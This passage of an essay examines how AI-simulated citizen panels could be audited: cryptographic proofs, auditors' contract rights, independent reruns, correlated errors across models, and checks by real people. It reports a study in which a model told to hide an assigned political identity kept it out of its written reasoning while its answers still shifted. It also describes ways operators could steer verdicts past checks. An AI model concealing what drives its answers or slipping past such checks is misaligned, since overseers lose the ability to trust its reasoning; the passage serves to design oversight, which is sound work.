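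Replaying a run requires the weights, which developers of closed models will not hand over. Cryptographic proofs may let auditors check a run without them. *From Models to Services* describes zkLLM, a system that can prove in less than 15 minutes that a model of up to 13 billion parameters produced a given answer. If 100 citizens each spoke four times and every speech needed its own proof, the proofs could take up to 100 hours. The leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters.

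*FlashProve-Next* (2026) is designed for large commercial services. Its proof is meant to be checkable on an ordinary computer and to show that an answer came from the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule the provider had committed to, without revealing the weights. An answer can pass even if a small fraction of its tokens (words or parts of words) break the sampling rule. This hardly matters in a long speech, but a vote may be a single number. If the tolerance were 1 percent, an operator could alter one number in a 200-token answer and the answer would still pass. Each vote would therefore need its own proof.

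All of these methods can prove what was used in a run, but none can prove that the run was fair. An operator could use a model that leans strongly to one side, a slanted briefing and a moderator who keeps proposing 5 percent, and would still pass every check if all three had been declared in advance.

Reading the model's written reasoning in the log can't replace testing, because the reasoning may omit what influenced the answers. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an experiment where a model answered political questions while impersonating Democrats or Republicans. With simple instructions, the political identity appeared in its reasoning in 18 to 89 percent of cases. When the model was told to hide the identity, it never appeared in the reasoning, yet the answers shifted at least as much. A complete log would show that instruction because it was in the prompt, but would not reveal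 a bias that came from training.

### Who would audit, and with what rights

If the government that commissions the panel also audits it, the auditor may be the party doing the steering. An auditor who reports to the legislature, or one chosen jointly by supporters and opponents of the policy, would be freer to publish an unwelcome finding. Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them work for AI developers or a handful of public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. An independent auditor may therefore have to borrow staff from a company with an interest in the result.

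Most of the auditor's rights would have to come from the contract, and the government has the most bargaining power before it signs. One useful right is to test each new version before using it, as the Department of War does with Claude. For a panel, the contract should also cover:

- unannounced questions to the deployed model, using the panel's real prompts
- supervised access to the weights before and after any fine-tuning
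- the raw recordings and every registered run, including discarded ones
- the right to publish the findings without the operator's or developer's approval

A developer could reasonably refuse to give an auditor a copy of its model's weights. The auditor could instead work on the developer's premises or send the developer tests to run, though sending tests means trusting the developer to run them honestly.

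The people being imitated can also help with the audit. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. That should include the welder's persona record, and he is best placed to notice that an edited interview has left out half of what he said. But the right would not let him inspect the model that fills in what the record leaves out.

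## Rerunning the deliberation independently

Another team can also repeat the deliberation, rather than only audit the operator's panel, to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. The repeat can reveal problems only in the parts that the second team replaces, because any bias in the parts it reuses will carry over to the new result.

### What each rerun can catch

Suppose the operator reports that 62 of 100 simulated citizens voted to set aside at least 5 percent of national income for distant generations. A second team can check this result in four main ways.

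| Rerun | What a different result may expose | What the rerun cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, code and persona records | False reporting, or an unusual run presented as typical | Bias in the model, procedure or records |
| Same model and records, new code | The effect of the briefing, moderator, turn order or stopping rule | Bias in the model or the records |
| New model, same records | Steering through the original model | Bias that both models share, or bias in the records |
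| New records gathered by another team | A slanted choice of people or evidence | Bias in the model or procedure, if the team reuses them |

Repeating the run with its original random seeds only tests whether the operator reported it truthfully. Using new seeds is more informative. If the published run had 62 votes in favour, but 50 new runs average 48 and only one reaches 62, the operator probably picked the published run from many.

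A team that writes new code should work from a plain description of the procedure, because copying the operator's programs would also copy any hidden instructions in them. If the result changes, the team can restore the original briefing, moderator and turn order one at a time to find out which of them affects the result.

A team that replaces the model needs the raw interviews, because summaries written by the original model could carry over its influence. Model-written personas had a similar effect in Li and colleagues' election simulations.

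New records will differ from the old ones partly by chance. If the public is evenly divided, the gap between two random samples of 100 people has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. So if a second team gets 52 votes where the operator got 62, that difference doesn't show that the operator chose its citizens unfairly.

In *AGORA*, Cho and Wu (2026) tested how the choice of participants affects simulated meetings about a public transport network. They selected groups of eight from the same 64 personas in eight ways, for example by favouring affluent older car owners or people who depend on buses. The network, travel demand and set of random seeds stayed the same. Who attended made little difference to the average outcome, though representative groups tended to do better on fairness and on the worst outcomes. When the agents could not criticise and revise the plan, who attended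 made no difference at all. A rerun with new participants should therefore repeat the whole discussion, since the effect of choosing them may appear only during discussion.

### Why agreement between models can mislead

If six companies' models all give about 62 votes, the government may overestimate how strongly their agreement supports that result. The companies train their models largely on the same web text, which now includes much text written by other companies' models, and use similar methods to turn the models into assistants. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, lists shared text and similar post-training among the likely reasons why models make the same errors. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, suggest shared data pipelines and contamination by model-written text as possible causes of similarity between models. In software engineering, *Builder,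 Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that having different vendors is weak evidence that models are independent, partly because vendors build on common base models. None of these works establishes how much each cause contributes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first set and 60 percent on the second, compared with 13 and 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated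 connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong.

Very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance:

*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

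If two models agree on 91 percent of questions and would agree on 82 percent by chance, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes to it.

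Most of those models are now old, but newer models' errors are similarly correlated. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixed set of questions, the errors of models from different developers had a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.53 for models from the same developer. On a harder set, the figures were 0.38 and 0.40. Switching to a rival developer's model therefore makes errors only slightly more independent.

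Different models can give similar answers to open-ended requests, which are closer to debate than multiple-choice questions are. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, and some shared whole phrases.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that such scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request can score highly even when they express different ideas, and between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs passed the 0.8 threshold Jiang and colleagues used. The original pairs still passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues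 also made the answers more varied just by rewording the prompt, so a second team has reason to write its own prompts as well as change the model.

### How much six models are worth

The value of extra models depends on how strongly their errors correlate. Suppose M models each estimate the same quantity, their errors have a standard deviation of s, and any two models' errors have a correlation of r. Then:

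*variance of the average = s² × [1 + (M − 1) × r] / M*

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the average. Suppose six models each estimate how many citizens in 100 would vote yes, with a spread of 15 points. If their errors are independent, the variance is 225 / 6, or 37.5, and the standard error is 6.1 points. If r is 0.6, the variance is 225 × 4 / 6, or 150, and the standard error is 12.2 points. Adding more models hardly helps, because the standard error cannot fall below 15 × √0.6, or 11.6 points.

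The models' agreement also makes their average look more precise than it is. Comparing the models with each other reveals only the error they do not share, which has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.4, or 9.5 points. An analyst who assumed the models were independent would divide this by √6 and report a standard error of 3.9 points, less than a third of the true standard error. In Jang and colleagues' reactor poll, the spread among the six models' final results implied a standard error of under 3 points, but their average was almost 18 points below the real panel's result.

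The formula also implies that six correlated models are equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5r) independent ones. The table applies this to several measured correlations. Two come from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates, and *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models on questions about images.

| Task | Correlation between different models' errors | Independent models that six are worth |
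|---|---|---|
| Hard exam questions (Chen) | 0.38 | 2.1 |
| Mixed exam questions (Chen) | 0.46 | 1.8 |
| Questions about images (*Hidden Clones*) | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Rough numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| Rating job applicants (Kim and colleagues) | About 0.65 | 1.4 |
| Forecasting events (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Spiro's figure probably overstates the problem. It comes from 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, and an unpredictable outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Spiro gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. The job-applicant ratings come closest to a matter of judgment, since Kim and colleagues measured the models' errors against a person's ratings.

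None of these tasks is about values, and models may well differ more in their opinions. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about party preference without telling them anything about the respondent. Matching the real distribution would have required changing between 27 and 72 percent of the answers, depending on the model. But models that differ can still all be wrong. On eight Korean policy questions, each of the six models that Jang and colleagues tested missed the real public's views by an average of 23 to 31 points.

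Even unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than the formula suggests. When Chen expanded the comparison to 67 models, all of them failed on the same 5.2 percent of the mathematics problems, more than twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs. That figure rests on only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

A majority vote among models can also discard the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, and the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Questions about values have no answer key to show which dissenting model to trust, so a report that gives only the majority verdict leaves out useful information.

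### What disagreement between models means

Suppose the operator's model produces 62 votes and five other models each produce about 40. The operator may have steered its model, or the models may have different default positions without any steering. The results may also be so unstable that a gap of this size means little.

The team should first check for instability by repeating the run on each model with new seeds and small changes in presentation. Every model needs this check because sensitivity to presentation can differ widely between models. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or to gain at the other's expense. Rewriting the same persona in a different format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage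 points, but another model's by only one point. The researchers ran each version 30 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

If the operator's model keeps producing about 62 votes, the team can vary how much information the model gets about each citizen. If the gap widens as the records get shorter, it probably comes from the model's default position. If the operator fine-tuned the model, the team can run the public release of the same model to find out where that default came from. If the public release produces 41 votes, the operator's training or instructions moved the result. If it also produces 62, the lean was there before the operator received the model.

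To check whether the developer steered the model, the team can ask it related questions, for example about pensions, public debt and climate. If its answers favour saving on all of them, the model may have a consistent leaning that its developer never planned. It is more suspicious if the model differs from other models only on the question the government commissioned. Neither pattern is proof, because a careful developer could train in a broad leaning, and a model that nobody steered could give unusual answers on one subject. Reruns can't settle the question, so the team also needs to audit the training data.

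The team should also not assume that the model with the unusual result is faulty. If five models share an error, an accurate sixth will look like an outlier.

### A protocol for reruns

Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need stronger checks, and they would require the most from simulations that inform policy. For the government's panel, a reasonable protocol would be:

1. **Publish the plan in advance.** The government names the question, the model versions, the number of runs and the voting rule. It also says how large a difference between results it will treat as a conflict.
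2. **Give the persona records to a third party.** A national statistics office, for example, could keep the raw interviews and run every model on them in its own secure facility. It could also hold back some of each person's answers, then use them to test how well each model imitates people.
3. **Use models from rival developers.** At least one should have public weights, and the models should come from more than one country. The held-back answers can show which models make different mistakes. A slightly less accurate model with different errors may add more than another leading model with the same ones.
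4. **Separate the teams.** Two teams write their own code and briefings, and two teams conduct their own interviews.
5. **Run every combination and report every run.** Six models, two procedures and two sets of interviews, each repeated 20 times, make 480 runs. The report should include failed runs and the range of configurations that Cummins recommends, with signed logs to prove what was used.
6. **Decide in advance what happens if the results conflict.** The simplest rule is that the simulation then has no verdict, and people decide without it.

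Running every combination of model and interview set helps locate the cause of a difference. If all six models produce about 60 votes with the operator's interviews and about 40 with the other team's, the choice of people probably explains the difference. If one model's results differ from the others' with both sets of interviews, the model is the likely cause.

The interviews would probably cost much more than the computing, but there is little reason to interview thousands of people. In Wang and colleagues' tests, results stabilized at about 50 to 100 simulated people, and adding more did not remove the systematic bias. Closed models are harder to include because the statistics office would probably have to send the interviews to the developer, with the interviewees' consent.

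### Checks by living people

If every model makes the same error, the government cannot discover it by commissioning more runs. One source of independent evidence is the people being simulated. The welder, for example, could read his simulation's speeches and say where it misrepresents him, particularly where it changes its mind.

His approval means less if he sees only one well-written argument. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), the philosophers Lazar and Manuali raise a similar doubt about an experiment in which a model wrote statements on abortion policy. Of the participants, 84 percent said the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. Lazar and Manuali reply that people might be more critical if the stakes were higher, and that the participants might have preferred a statement they never saw.

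In a better review, the reviewers would ask the welder for his own figure before he reads anything. They would then show him two speeches in his voice, the real one and one arguing for the opposite conclusion, without saying which is which. If he finds both equally convincing, his approval is not evidence that the simulation reasons as he does. If he prefers the real one, that is some evidence that it does, although reading the speeches may have changed his mind.

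Organisers can test the conclusion itself with a parallel human panel, in which randomly selected citizens deliberate on the same question, and compare the results. If 100 people split about evenly, the standard error of their vote is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The true figure is somewhat larger because people who deliberate together influence each other, but it is still much smaller than the limit of 11.6 points in the example with correlated models.

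The comparison should cover how opinions change as well as the final vote. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes studies that check whether changing a message has the same effect on simulated people as on real ones. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) takes its human benchmark from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 registered voters deliberated. The paper asks models the same questions before and after a briefing, without showing them their earlier answers. This keeps a model from simply repeating itself, as Jang and colleagues' agents tended to do once they had stated a position.

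The human panel also needs a briefing written by a separate team. If both panels read the same slanted briefing, they may agree because it misled them both.

Human panels are too expensive to check every decision under a plan like Leike's, so the checkers would have to choose decisions at random after the operator had published its verdicts. Suppose they check 30, and a human panel always exposes a steered verdict. They would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one steered verdict if the operator steered one in ten, but only a 26 percent chance if it steered one in a hundred. An operator who steered only the few most important decisions would probably avoid detection unless human panels checked all of those.

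### Should models deliberate in people's place?

Lazar and Manuali object to putting language models in charge of democratic decisions even if the models predict people's views well. They argue that a procedure for settling conflicts between people's interests must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable. A majority vote, with protection for basic rights and persistent minorities, meets these conditions. Everyone can understand it, and those who lose can see that they lost, which gives them a reason to accept the result. When a language model produces the result, a different random seed might have produced a different result, and the losers cannot inspect how the model produced it.

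Independent reruns answer part of this objection. They can show how much the random seed matters, and they let opponents of a policy test the result with a model they choose. But a protocol with 480 runs is not simple, and most citizens would have to trust experts to interpret it.

Reruns do not answer the objection about participation. Lazar and Manuali value politics partly because people take part in it and can change their views by meeting those who disagree with them. If a simulated nurse persuades the simulated welder, the real nurse and welder still disagree, and neither has learned anything about the other. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that agents would match the variety of human thinking or come up with new proposals as politically active people do. They accept that a "virtual political sphere" might one day reproduce some of these benefits, and they support using language models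 in informal public discussion, for example to help people find information.

The main reply is that people cannot deliberate fast enough if rivals are about to take irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems. A fast simulation could at least examine the main arguments before they do. Jang and colleagues, who advise against using simulated publics to predict real ones, agree that cost and time limit how often people can deliberate.

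This reply is strongest for decisions that cannot wait. A society able to stop everyone from settling the stars while a simulation runs for a year might also be able to wait longer and let people think for themselves. Speed also makes the discussion harder for people to check. Someone who reads at the pace of ordinary conversation could follow only a thousandth of a discussion that runs a thousand times faster, and would need another model to select passages or summarise the rest.

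A compromise would be to let simulations develop the arguments and options quickly, then put the important conclusions to a human vote. Losers would have the same reason to accept the result as in any other vote. People would also need a way to add their own options to the ballot, in case the model had left some out.
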